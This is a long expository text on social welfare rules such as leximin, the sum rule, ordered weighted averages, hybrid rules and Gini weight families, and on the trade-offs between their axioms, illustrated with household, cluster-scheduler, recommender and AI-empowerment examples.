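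Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to model an impersonal point of view. If that is right, the Chicago job example shows little about how to treat several people whose positions are already known.

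In one of Harsanyi's cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says under Rawls's principle the drug would go to the cancer patient, because that patient is the less fortunate of the two.

This depends on how one scores the outcomes. Whoever goes without the drug presumably dies now. If utility means remaining life, the lowest utility is zero either way, so leximin compares the second-lowest utilities and treats the otherwise healthy patient, who would live longer. Leximin treats the cancer patient only if the utilities also include something, such as past years of illness, that would leave him worse off if he died now than the other patient would be if left to die instead.

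The next case is harder for leximin. A society of two has a surplus that it can't divide. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and passion for the subject, or train a severely disabled person, who might learn to tie his shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. Suppose the mathematician would rise from 70 to 95 and the disabled person from 20 to 21. Leximin ranks (70, 21) above (95, 20), so it favors the training. In a variation, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly help one disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many gifted people of higher education. Leximin favors the treatment no matter how many students lose their places.

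Rawls knew about such implications and thought they were morally right. He appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. On this view, denying someone a benefit because another person would gain more from it uses the first person as a means to a larger total. Harsanyi answers that using a person means using their body or abilities, which nobody does by giving a shared resource to someone else. He adds that if refusing a benefit counted as using someone, refusing the mathematician a large benefit to give someone else a trivial one would be worse.

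Harsanyi seems to have the better argument here. The mathematician and the disabled person both want the same surplus and neither has a prior right to it, so Kant's principle alone doesn't determine who should get it.

Rawls has a better reply, which is that his principle concerns the basic institutions of a society and measures people's positions by primary goods, not utilities. In 1974 he wrote that maximin was not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. He also considered representative members of social groups rather than every individual, probably for practical reasons, according to d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985). The shoelace case lies outside the theory because it involves two people, one decision and a comparison of satisfactions.

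This defends Rawls but not the use of leximin in a household assistant or a cluster scheduler. Those systems make single choices and compare utilities, so a designer who picks leximin can't cite Rawls's theory as support.

### The aggregation dilemma

Harsanyi's examples show the danger of ignoring the number of people affected, but giving numbers unlimited weight is also dangerous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, under equipment that gives him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, no matter how many people are watching. Under the sum rule, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. If Jones would gain 50 points and each viewer would lose 0.001, any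 audience of more than 50,000 would be large enough.

Leximin frees Jones if he is the worst-off. It would also interrupt the match to relieve the worst-off person of an itch. An attractive rule would avoid both results, so it would have to meet two demands. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, state them roughly as follows:

- **Non-aggregative priority.** For any gain to a worst-off person, there is a loss so small that the gain outweighs it even if every one of the best-off people bears that loss, however many there are.
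- **Minimal aggregation.** If one person's loss is small enough and everyone else's gains are large enough, the change is an improvement.

Both demands are weak, but Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that the two conflict if the rule also satisfies *replication invariance*, which means that copying everyone in a population the same number of times doesn't change the ranking.

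Suppose a rule accepts a loss of 0.1 for each of the best-off in return for a gain of 1 for one of the worst-off. Two people have utilities of 10 and 90, and we make 500 copies of each. For each person at 10 in turn, we raise their utility to 11 and take 0.1 from everyone at the top. The rule accepts all 500 steps, which leave 500 people at 11 and 500 at 40. By replication invariance, the rule must also rank (11, 40) above (10, 90) for the original two people.

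The rule first accepted a loss of 0.1 for a gain of 1, and now accepts a loss of 50 for the same gain. With a smaller gain and more copies, the ratio of loss to gain can be as large as we like. So a rule that doesn't let tiny gains add up must give full priority to the worst-off. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, strengthens non-aggregative priority so that it protects anyone who is worse off than those who bear the small losses. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with Pareto, anonymity and replication invariance, so it can be derived without assuming Hammond equity.

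In a questionnaire study, *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) found that a majority of participants rejected both extremes. People can hold this view consistently by giving up replication invariance.

An ordered weighted average with steep weights can violate replication invariance, because copying everyone can reverse its ranking. Suppose the best-off person gets a weight of 1, the next person 2, the next 4 and so on. With two people, (5, 5) scores 15 and (3, 10) scores 16, so the unequal vector ranks higher. If each person is copied once, (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66, so the equal vector ranks higher. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance too plausible to abandon. The condition matters little for Ana, Ben and Chi, because a household of three will never be copied. It matters more for a cluster scheduler,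 where the preferred schedule could change if every account were duplicated, even though the proportions stayed the same.

In large populations, such weights also come close to absolute priority. Sakamoto considers a million people and weights that shrink by a factor of only 1.01 from each position to the next, applied to the square roots of utilities. This rule ranks having everyone at 100 above having one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and all the others at 300. A gain of 10 for one person therefore outweighs a loss of 200 for each of 999,000 others.

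### The price of fairness

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan schedules and allocate resources, ask how much of the total is lost under a fair rule. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines this price as the difference between the largest possible total and the total under the fair rule, divided by the largest possible total. In the household, the largest total is 195, under A, and leximin's choice has a total of 127, so the price is 35%.

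For maximin with n beneficiaries, their bound on the price is

1 − 4n / (n + 1)².

The bound holds if utilities are never negative, every person's best attainable utility is the same (say 1), and the set of attainable utility vectors is convex. Convexity here means that the controller can mix actions, and each person's utility mixes in the same proportion. For example, spending half the week on each of two plans gives each person the average of their utilities from the two plans. The bound also covers leximin, because leximin always picks one of maximin's best actions.

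The proof mixes the plan that has the largest total, S, with each person's favourite plan. A share m of the time goes to the first plan, which gives each person at most m because nobody gets more than 1 from it. The remaining time goes to people's favourite plans, to bring each person up to m. Together they need nm − mS, and 1 − m is available, so everyone can reach m = 1 / (n + 1 − S). The fair total is then at least n / (n + 1 − S). The ratio of this lower limit to S is smallest when S = (n + 1) / 2, which gives the bound.

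| Beneficiaries | Largest possible price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 99 | 96% |

A shared machine shows how the loss in total welfare can get so large. Suppose five of its nine users can run their jobs together, while each of the other four needs exclusive use of it. The sum rule gives all the time to the five, for a total of 5. Maximin divides the time into five equal parts, one for the group and one for each of the others. Everybody gets 0.2, so the total is 1.8, 64% less.

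The bound describes the worst case, so a particular scheduler may lose far less. The household exceeds the 25% limit for three people because the bound assumes that everyone has the same best attainable utility, whereas Ana's is 42, Ben's is 90 and Chi's is 95. Mixing plans would not help, because any time away from D would take Ana below 42. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) confirms that the 2011 bound is the best possible when everyone's maximum is equal, and it derives another for unequal maxima.

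Calling the lost total a "price" also treats the sum rule as the standard. If leximin is the standard, the "price" of the sum rule is the 32 points Ana loses when the household chooses A instead of D.

### Rules that limit the priority

Hybrid rules give priority to the worst-off until doing so takes too much from other people. In 2012, the operations researchers John Hooker and H. Paul Williams proposed one with a single adjustable number, Δ. For a fixed group, their rule is equivalent to giving each person a score and adding up the scores. A person's score is either the lowest utility in the group or their own utility minus Δ, whichever is larger. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off gets the same score as the worst-off, so raising the lowest utility raises their scores too. When everyone else is more than Δ above the worst-off, the rule ranks actions by total utility.

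With Δ at 30, action B scores 40 + 40 + 60 = 140. A scores 135, D 126 and C 120, so the household gets B. It gets A if Δ is below 25 and D if Δ is above 44. The designer therefore has to decide how large a gap still justifies priority, which the household can at least discuss.

Under A, Ana is 80 points behind Ben, so with Δ at 30 the rule gives her no priority. Moving 10 points from Chi to Ben in B lowers the score from 140 to 130, which violates the transfer principle. Raising Ben from 45 to 55 without taking points from anyone else leaves the score at 140, so the rule permits the same kind of waste as maximin. Violet Chen and Hooker later addressed the neglect of people just above the bottom. Their method maximises a series of scores, fixing the lowest utility first and then turning to the next, much as leximin extends maximin.

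Sakamoto's hybrid uses a fixed poverty line instead of a gap. It takes the average utility, subtracts a penalty for the total amount by which people fall below the line, and uses a number λ between 0 and 1 to set the balance:

score = (1 − λ) × average − λ × total shortfall.

Suppose the line is at 50. The total shortfall is 40 under A, 15 under B, 10 under C and 23 under D. With λ at 0.5, C scores 22.0, B 21.7, A 12.5 and D 9.7, so C now wins with all four plans available. D can't beat C at any λ, because its shortfall is larger and its average is lower. The rule still satisfies Pareto, anonymity and the transfer principle, although a transfer between two people on the same side of the line leaves the score unchanged.

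This rule avoids the aggregation dilemma by letting λ depend on the size of the population, which breaks replication invariance. Sakamoto also shows that large gains for a sufficient *share* of the population can outweigh one person's small loss without giving up priority for the worst-off. But if a fixed *number* of winners, such as a thousand, is always enough to outweigh that loss, aggregation conflicts with priority for the worst-off even without replication invariance.

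The hybrid can still sacrifice someone for large gains to others. Sakamoto gives the example of a nation of 100 million people, with the line at 0 and λ at 0.2. The rule ranks an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100. He suggests replacing each utility in the average with a value that levels off below some ceiling. This limits how much the majority's gains can count against one person's suffering, but it also makes improvements for people who are already well off count for almost nothing.

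## Ordered weighted averages and what they protect

A hybrid rule gives the worst-off priority up to some gap or poverty line. An ordered weighted average instead sets how much a gain to the worst-off counts relative to gains to others. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one point for the worst-off of three people counts as much as 1⅔ points for the middle person or 2½ points for the best-off, as long as their order stays the same. With these weights, the household rejects plan D, which leximin would choose.

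An OWA strengthens a worse-off person's claim against a better-off person's, but it does little to guarantee anyone a minimum level of utility. B scores 51.5, and a plan that left Ana at 4 would beat it if Ben and Chi were both at 100. Leximin would never choose that plan while D was available.

### Which weights satisfy which condition

Positive weights satisfy Pareto even when someone's gain moves them past somebody else. If Ben rises from 45 to 95 under B, the sorted vector changes from (40, 45, 90) to (40, 90, 95), so two entries rise and none falls. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007), in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities*, show that with a negative weight, a gain that harms nobody can lower the value. If everyone up to some position is at 0 and everyone above it is at 1, raising the person in that position to 1 changes the value by exactly that position's weight.

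Anonymity holds whatever the weights are, but the transfer principle depends on the differences between them. Moving 10 points from Chi to Ben in action B changes the value by 10 times the difference between the second and third weights.

| Weights | Move 10 points from Chi to Ben | Give Chi 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +1 | +2 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | +3.3 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | +2.5 |
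| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −2 | +5 |

An ordered weighted average with equal weights is indifferent to transfers of welfare between beneficiaries, and one with two equal adjacent weights is indifferent to transfers between those two positions. A zero weight on the best-off position permits the same waste as maximin, because gains to the best-off don't count. Weights that rise from the worst-off to the best-off satisfy Pareto and anonymity but favour transfers from the poor to the rich.

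### Two other ways to write the rule

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define welfare as an average in which a planner attaches a weight to each person, for example a higher one to people with low incomes. An OWA with falling weights equals the lowest such average across all ways of assigning its weights to people. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can be assigned to Ana, Ben and Chi in six ways. For action B, these give averages of 51.5, 52.5, 56, 57.5, 66 and 66.5, so the OWA value is 51.5.

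If a better-off person held a larger weight than a worse-off one, swapping the two weights would lower the sum. So the lowest sum gives the largest weight to the worst-off person, the next largest to the second worst-off, and so on. If the weights instead rose from the worst-off person to the best-off, the sorted sum would be the highest of the six sums.

*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses this form to prove that the rule is concave, which means that a mixture of two plans scores at least as much as the average of their scores. Suppose the household could alternate between B, with utilities (40, 45, 90), and its mirror image, with utilities (90, 45, 40). Each scores 51.5. Half a week of each gives (65, 45, 65), which scores 55. Under the sum rule, alternating has no benefit because the total is 175 in every case.

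An OWA is also a weighted sum of the totals of the worst-off person, the two worst-off, the three worst-off and so on. If Tₖ is the total utility of the k worst-off people, then

W(u) = (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + wₙTₙ.

For action B, the totals are 40, 85 and 175, and the differences between the weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The value is 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 85 + 0.2 × 175 = 51.5, as before. The linear program that computes the best action starts from this form.

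| Action | Worst-off | Two worst-off | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 195 |
| B | 40 | 85 | 175 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 162 |
| D | 42 | 84 | 127 |

Economists call such a list of totals a *generalized Lorenz curve*. If one action's total were at least as high as another's in every column and higher in at least one, every OWA with positive, falling weights would rank that action higher. As *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) recounts, Shorrocks and Kakwani proved in the 1980s that a wide range of welfare functions, not only OWAs, rank a distribution higher if its curve is higher at every point.

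In the household, no plan is ahead of another in this way, so the choice depends on the weights. Each of the four plans wins under some set of decreasing weights, even C, which wins with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, apply the same form to recommender systems, which rank films or songs for many users. A designer who worries about the worst-served tenth of users can put part of the weight on that group's total and the rest on everyone's total. Do and Usunier show that maximising an OWA with strictly falling weights gives a ranking policy that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. Conversely, each such policy maximises some OWA, because their system can mix any two policies by choosing rankings at random. Without mixing, an action could be undominated and still not maximise any OWA.

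In tests on film and music data with up to 15,000 users and items, the approach gave better trade-offs between users' utility and equal exposure for items than earlier methods did. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since the method directly optimises the Gini index of exposure, which is also the measure of equality in the comparison.

### Weymark's axioms

Weymark derived the formula from four conditions on how a planner ranks utility vectors. Miranda and colleagues restate them as follows:

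1. **Order.** The planner can rank any two vectors, and the rankings are consistent with one another.
2. **Continuity.** If one vector is strictly better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to the utilities.
3. **Symmetry.** This is anonymity under another name.
4. **Weak independence of income source.** Take two vectors that list the same people in the same order from worst-off to best-off, and add to both a third vector with that order. The ranking of the first two does not change.

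The name of the fourth axiom comes from income. Suppose a planner prefers one distribution of wages to another. Adding the same dividends to both should not reverse the preference if the same people are poorest and richest throughout.

This axiom makes the rule linear within a fixed ranking. Suppose the planner is indifferent between (40, 50, 90) and (43, 45, 90), so that 3 points for Ana are as good as 5 for Ben. Adding (2, 4, 5), which ranks the three people in the same order, to both gives (42, 54, 95) and (45, 49, 95), and the planner must be indifferent between these too. So 3 points for Ana are as good as 5 for Ben whenever Ana is worst-off, Ben second and Chi best-off. When the rate of exchange between every pair of people is constant in this way, a weighted sum can represent the rule.

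Without the restriction to a common order, the axiom and symmetry would together force a one-for-one exchange between beneficiaries, which is the sum rule. If the axiom also covered additions that put Ana ahead of Ben, 3 points for Ana would still have to be worth as much as 5 for Ben, but symmetry would require 5 points for Ana to be worth as much as 3 for Ben.

Leximin satisfies every axiom except continuity. It ranks (40.01, 41, 41) above (40, 90, 95), and would do so however small Ana's advantage was, but the ranking reverses when her advantage is exactly zero. So within Weymark's system, a planner who wants to avoid such jumps has to give the worst-off person's gains a finite weight relative to other people's gains.

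The four axioms on their own permit any weights, even negative ones. Pareto makes the weights positive, and the transfer principle makes them decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. The fourth axiom is the easiest to doubt. If Ana is worst-off both when she is at 5 and when she is at 80, her weight is 0.5 in both cases, so the planner can't give more weight to her next point when she is at 5.

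### When an unaffected person changes the choice

Suppose the assistant must choose between two new plans, E and F. E gives Ana 20 and Ben 50, while F gives Ana 30 and Ben 34. Chi has the same utility under both plans, but with the usual weights, the choice still depends on Chi's level.

| Chi's utility | Value of E | Value of F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0 | 45.2 | F |
| 0 | 16.0 | 15.8 | E |

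F gives Ana 10 more points and Ben 16 fewer. When Chi has 100, Ana and Ben are in positions 1 and 2, with weights 0.5 and 0.3. A point for Ana then counts as much as 1⅔ points for Ben, so her gain outweighs his loss. When Chi has 0, Ana and Ben are in positions 2 and 3, with weights 0.3 and 0.2. A point for Ana then counts as much as 1½ points for Ben, so her gain no longer outweighs his loss.

This is a failure of separability, which *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) lists as a basic requirement on judgements of social welfare.

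Every OWA that satisfies the transfer principle violates separability once there are three people. If Chi is above the other two people, the rate of exchange between those two is w₁/w₂. If Chi is below both, it is w₂/w₃. If Chi is between them, it is w₁/w₃, which is the product of the other two rates. Separability requires all three rates to be the same number r, so r = r × r. Since the weights are positive, r is 1 and the weights are equal, which the transfer principle rules out.

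With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three rates run from 1.5 to 2.5. An exchange goes ahead whatever Chi's level if it takes less than 1.5 points from the better-off person for each point it gives the worse-off one, and it never goes ahead if it takes more than 2.5. Between those limits, whether it goes ahead can depend on Chi's level.

Maximin has the same defect. It prefers F when Chi has 100 and is indifferent when Chi has 0. Leximin avoids this defect because an unaffected person adds the same entry to both sorted vectors, which doesn't change which vector is higher at the first position where they differ.

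The failure also makes an OWA harder to apply. Under leximin or the sum rule, a designer can leave out anyone whom none of the available actions affects. But a cluster scheduler that uses an OWA to settle a conflict between two laboratories needs the utility of every other account, including those with no jobs in the queue. Including or omitting an unaffected account can change which laboratory the scheduler favors.

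### Why separability leads to the sum or leximin

Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, identified the rules available to a planner who insists on separability. They assumed at least three people, independence, Pareto and anonymity. They also assumed that the planner can compare both levels and gains, so that only the common zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Under these conditions, the rule must be leximin, leximax or a version of the sum rule that always ranks a larger total higher but may have its own way of breaking ties. Even a weak equity requirement excludes leximax.

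The reason so few rules qualify is easiest to see when the rule is continuous. With three or more people, separability and continuity together mean that the planner can apply some function f to each person's utility and add up the results. If f is the square root, the planner chooses B in the earlier household example, where B scores 22.5 and A scores 22.4. If the utility scale is then restated to run from 100 to 200, which adds 100 to everyone's utility, A scores 38.2 and B scores 37.7. The planner now chooses A, although nobody's situation has changed. The choice stays the same under every such change of zero and unit only if f is a straight line, which gives the sum rule. Leximin becomes possible again if the planner gives up continuity.

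An OWA with falling weights is continuous, favours the worse-off and gives the same choice on either scale, but it is not separable.

### Whether relative position should matter

One defence of the OWA is that the choice between E and F does affect Chi. Chi's utility is the same under both, but the distance between Chi and the others changes. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* describes the welfare function behind the Gini index as capturing *relative deprivation*, the idea that people are worse off for having less than those around them.

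A special case studied by the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath and Itzhak Gilboa, which Miranda and colleagues also discuss, makes this explicit. It takes the total utility and subtracts a fraction δ of every gap between two people:

value = total − δ × (sum of the gaps between all pairs).

This is an OWA with evenly spaced weights. For three people, the weights are 1 + 2δ, 1 and 1 − 2δ, so δ = 0.25 puts them in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. E scores 130 and F 129 when Chi has 100, but E scores 45 and F 47 when Chi has 0. Chi's level again decides the choice, but in the opposite direction from before.

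Moving from E to F narrows the gap between Ana and Ben from 30 to 4, whatever Chi's level. If Chi is at 0, the move also reduces the total of the gaps to Chi from 70 to 64. If Chi is at 100, that total grows from 130 to 136, which offsets part of the reduction between Ana and Ben. A designer who counts gaps therefore has a reason to let Chi's level matter. But this reason favours F more strongly when Chi is poor, so it can't justify weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which favour F when Chi is rich.

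The defence also risks counting the same harm twice. If falling behind hurts Chi, a full measure of Chi's utility already includes that hurt. Chi's utility would then differ between E and F, and separability would not apply. The appeal to relative position is stronger when the numbers are incomes or hours with the car, because those measures leave out how people feel about having less than others.

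### Separable ways to favour the worse-off

A planner who finds the OWA's dependence on bystanders unacceptable can still favour the worse-off by adding up a concave function of each person's utility. Such a function rises more slowly as utility increases, so a point is worth more to someone who has less. The sum of square roots is one example. Three families are common:

- **Power means** raise each utility to a power q below 1, take the average, and then reverse the power. With q = ½ they rank actions in the same way as the sum of square roots. As q falls towards minus infinity, they approach the lowest utility, so they come close to maximin.
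- **The Nash product** multiplies the utilities together. It ranks actions in the same way as the sum of their logarithms and is the limit of the power means as q approaches 0.
- **Kolm functions** give each person a penalty that shrinks by a constant factor for each extra point, for example by half for every 10 points, and minimise the total.

In the household, B ranks highest under both square roots and the Nash product. C ranks highest under the power mean with q = −1 and the Kolm function whose penalty halves every 10 points.

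These rules weight a person's gains by how badly off that person is, whereas an OWA weights them by rank. The Nash product weights small gains in inverse proportion to each person's utility. With Ana at 10 and Chi at 95, as in plan A, a small gain for Ana offsets a loss about 9.5 times as large for Chi. If the two were at 90 and 95, their gains would count almost equally. Under the OWA, a gain for the worst-off person counts 2.5 times as much as the same gain for the best-off person in both cases. That seems too low when one person is in serious need and too high when both are doing well.

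The concave sums have this advantage, but they depend on how welfare is scaled. The Nash product and the power means need a meaningful zero. Kolm functions don't, but they need a meaningful unit. For example, if the household's scale ran from 0 to 1,000 and the penalty still halved every 10 points, the choice would change from C to D.

| Rule | Separable | Continuous | Same choice if everyone's zero moves | Same choice if everyone's unit changes | Transfer principle |
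|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OWA, falling weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power means, q below 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kolm functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each row contains one "No". By Gevers and Deschamps's result, no rule for three or more people that satisfies independence, Pareto and anonymity can avoid this. The choice of rule therefore depends on what the utilities measure. If they are hours of access to a machine, zero corresponds to no access, so the power means and the Nash product are reasonable. If they come from a questionnaire with an arbitrary range, an OWA or leximin is safer.

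Another argument for the OWA, from Do and Usunier, is that varying its weights can produce every Lorenz-efficient outcome. A designer who uses sums of powers can adjust only the exponent, which in general can't produce them all. The OWA weights are also easy to interpret, because each difference between neighbouring weights is the importance of one group of worst-off people.

### An AI objective that takes the separable route

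In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should increase people's power instead of their utility. They measure a person's power by how many goals the person could achieve and how reliably, so the system does not have to guess what anyone wants. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. For example, one goal gives 0 bits, two give 1, and four give 2.

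Heitzig and Potham require a score that combines many people's power to satisfy anonymity, continuity, and "independence of unconcerned agents" (separability), and to rise whenever anyone gains power. The score must then be a sum of some function of each person's power, or an increasing function of such a sum. The transfer principle requires the function applied to each person's power to be concave. Many functions meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham choose −2^(−ξ × bits), a Kolm function in which ξ is the degree of inequality aversion.

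At ξ = 1, a person with k sure options contributes −1/k to the score. Going from two options to one, and so losing the last real choice, lowers the score by 0.5. Another person who starts with two options can never add as much as 0.5, however many more they gain. A loss is easier to offset when both people have many options. If they have the same large number, two extra options for one person make up for the other losing one. If the gainer starts with twice as many as the loser, it takes at least five.

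Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this function from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They require that adding a person with unlimited power leave the score unchanged, and that delaying everybody's goals equally leave the ranking of situations unchanged. Such a delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, so it is equivalent to shifting a common zero point. Together with the transfer principle, these conditions leave only the Kolm form. The need for a meaningful unit is less of a problem here than with utility, because one more bit always means twice as many sure options.

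The last choice is protected only against gains to a limited number of other people. The 2026 paper shows that no gains for k others who start at 1 bit can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this covers one other person. If two others each go from two options to more than four, their gains outweigh the loss. Protecting someone against a million others requires ξ of about 20, and then having one bit less power makes a person's next small gain count about a million times as much. The rule is then close to leximin again, as the aggregation dilemma would suggest. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that so much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights.

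According to the theory in both papers, the system should divide a resource equally between two people unless power grows much faster than the resource itself. The 2025 paper's simulation had one robot and one human, who stood behind a locked door in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Because there was only one human, the runs provide no evidence about how the system would treat several people.

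## Setting the weights

In the household, steeper weights move the choice from A through B and C to D.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 65.0 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 42.3 | A |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 42.2 | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 42.1 | C |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 14.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 42.0 | D |

The third row moves 0.1 of the weight in the second row from the best-off position to the worst-off. That extra weight goes to Ana, but she has 40 under both B and C, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. C wins because Ben's weight is now three times Chi's, up from one and a half times. Moving from B to C gives Ben 15 points and takes 28 from Chi, so C beats B whenever the second weight is more than 28/15 times the third.

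### Weights as exchange rates

Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. Suppose a change gives the worst-off person g points and takes l points from each of the others, and everyone keeps their place in the order. The other weights add up to 1 − w₁, so the gain outweighs the losses when

w₁g > (1 − w₁)l.

| Weight on the worst-off | Largest loss to each other person that one point for the worst-off can justify |
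|---|---|
| ⅓ (equal weights, three people) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

A first weight of 0.95 is too high for anyone who would refuse to take 18 points from each of two people to give a third person one point.

The first weight sets how much each of the others can lose in exchange for a gain to the worst-off person, however many others there are. With a first weight of 0.5 and a thousand beneficiaries, a one-point gain for the worst-off person outweighs a loss of 0.9 points for each of the other 999, about 899 points in total.

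### Families with one adjustable number

A designer can discuss three weights one by one, but hardly forty. It is easier to choose a formula that produces all the weights from a single number. The best-known one is the single-parameter Gini family, which Weymark and Donaldson (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, introduced. For n people and a parameter θ of at least 1, the weight at position k is

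wₖ = ((n − k + 1)^θ − (n − k)^θ) / n^θ.

| θ | Weights for three people | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 42.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 42.1 | C |
| 6 | 0.912, 0.086, 0.001 | 17.0 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 42.0 | D |

When θ is a whole number, the value of an action is the average, over many repetitions, of the lowest utility among θ people drawn at random from the group, with each person's name put back before the next draw. With θ = 2, there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. Ana has the lowest utility in five of them, Ben in three and Chi in one, which gives the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

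Under this family, A is best up to a θ of about 1.75, then C up to about 5.7, and then D. B is never best, because it beats A only when θ is above about 1.87, and C already beats B from about 1.52. Under other families, different plans are never best.

| Family | Weights for three people | Choices as the weights get steeper |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | For example 3 : 2 : 1 | A, C |
| Single-parameter Gini | 3^θ − 2^θ : 2^θ − 1 : 1 | A, C, D |
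| Mix of average and minimum | Extra weight on position 1, the others equal | A, B, D |
| Fixed ratio | 1 : r : r², with r below 1 | A, B, C, D |

The fixed ratio picks B when r is between about 0.54 and 0.62. Evenly spaced weights never pick D, because the best-off person's weight would have to be negative. The mix of average and minimum never picks C, because it gives Ben and Chi equal weight and B gives them more in total. So a designer who gives the household a single parameter to set may already have ruled out a plan, even if the household can set it freely.

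### When people join the group

The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 cover only three people, so the household needs a new set if a lodger moves in. A formula can supply weights for a group of any size, but formulas differ in how much protection one person keeps as the group grows.

| Weight on the worst-off person | 3 people | 10 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parameter Gini, θ = 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
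| Fixed ratio, r = 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half average, half minimum | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The single-parameter Gini gives the worst-off fraction of a group the same share of the weight whatever the group's size. With θ = 2, the worst-off tenth gets 19% of the weight whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. This family therefore satisfies replication invariance, meaning that copying every member does not change the evaluation. However, it gives a single person at the bottom of a large group little protection. Among a thousand people, one point for that person counts only about twice as much as a point for an average member.

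A fixed ratio instead protects a set number of people. With r = 0.6 and a thousand beneficiaries, the ten worst-off get 99.4% of the weight, which is hard to defend for a cluster scheduler with a thousand accounts. In a household, a fixed ratio has the advantage that the exchange rate between Ana and Ben changes only when someone joins whose welfare falls between theirs. Under the single-parameter Gini with θ = 2, a newcomer who is better off than both lowers the rate from 5/3 to 7/5.

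### Unequal entitlements

An OWA is anonymous, so it must be modified when some beneficiaries have stronger claims. One method is to count those beneficiaries more than once. For example, the satellite users with shares of one sixth, one third and one half count as one, two and three people in a group of six. With θ = 2, the six weights are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 36. The utilities (1, 5, 10) then score 5.0 and (10, 5, 1) score 2.1, because the second vector gives the largest shareholder the lowest utility.

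The method also works for shares that don't correspond to whole numbers of copies. If a person holds a share p, and the people worse off than that person hold a share q between them, the single-parameter Gini gives the person a weight of

(1 − q)^θ − (1 − q − p)^θ.

Copies have little effect under leximin. They can break a tie when two actions have the same lowest utility, but if the lowest utilities differ, leximin ranks the action with the higher lowest utility first, however small the worst-off person's share is.

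Another method divides each person's utility by their share before sorting. Suppose a laboratory that paid for half of a cluster gets 40 hours, and one that paid for a sixth gets 20. The second laboratory gets fewer hours, but the first is worse off relative to its share, since 40 divided by 1/2 is 80 and 20 divided by 1/6 is 120. This method suits cases where people have a claim to a proportion of something measurable. It would be a strange way to treat pain, because it would give a major funder's headache priority over an equally bad headache in someone with a smaller share.

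### Weights steep enough to reproduce leximin

If utilities come in steps, an OWA with steep enough weights ranks actions exactly as leximin does. Let s be the smallest possible difference between two utilities and M the range from the lowest to the highest. Suppose two sorted vectors first differ at position k. One of them is at least s higher there, which is worth at least wₖs. At every later position it can be at most M lower. It is sure to score higher if, for every position k before the last,

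wₖs > M(wₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ).

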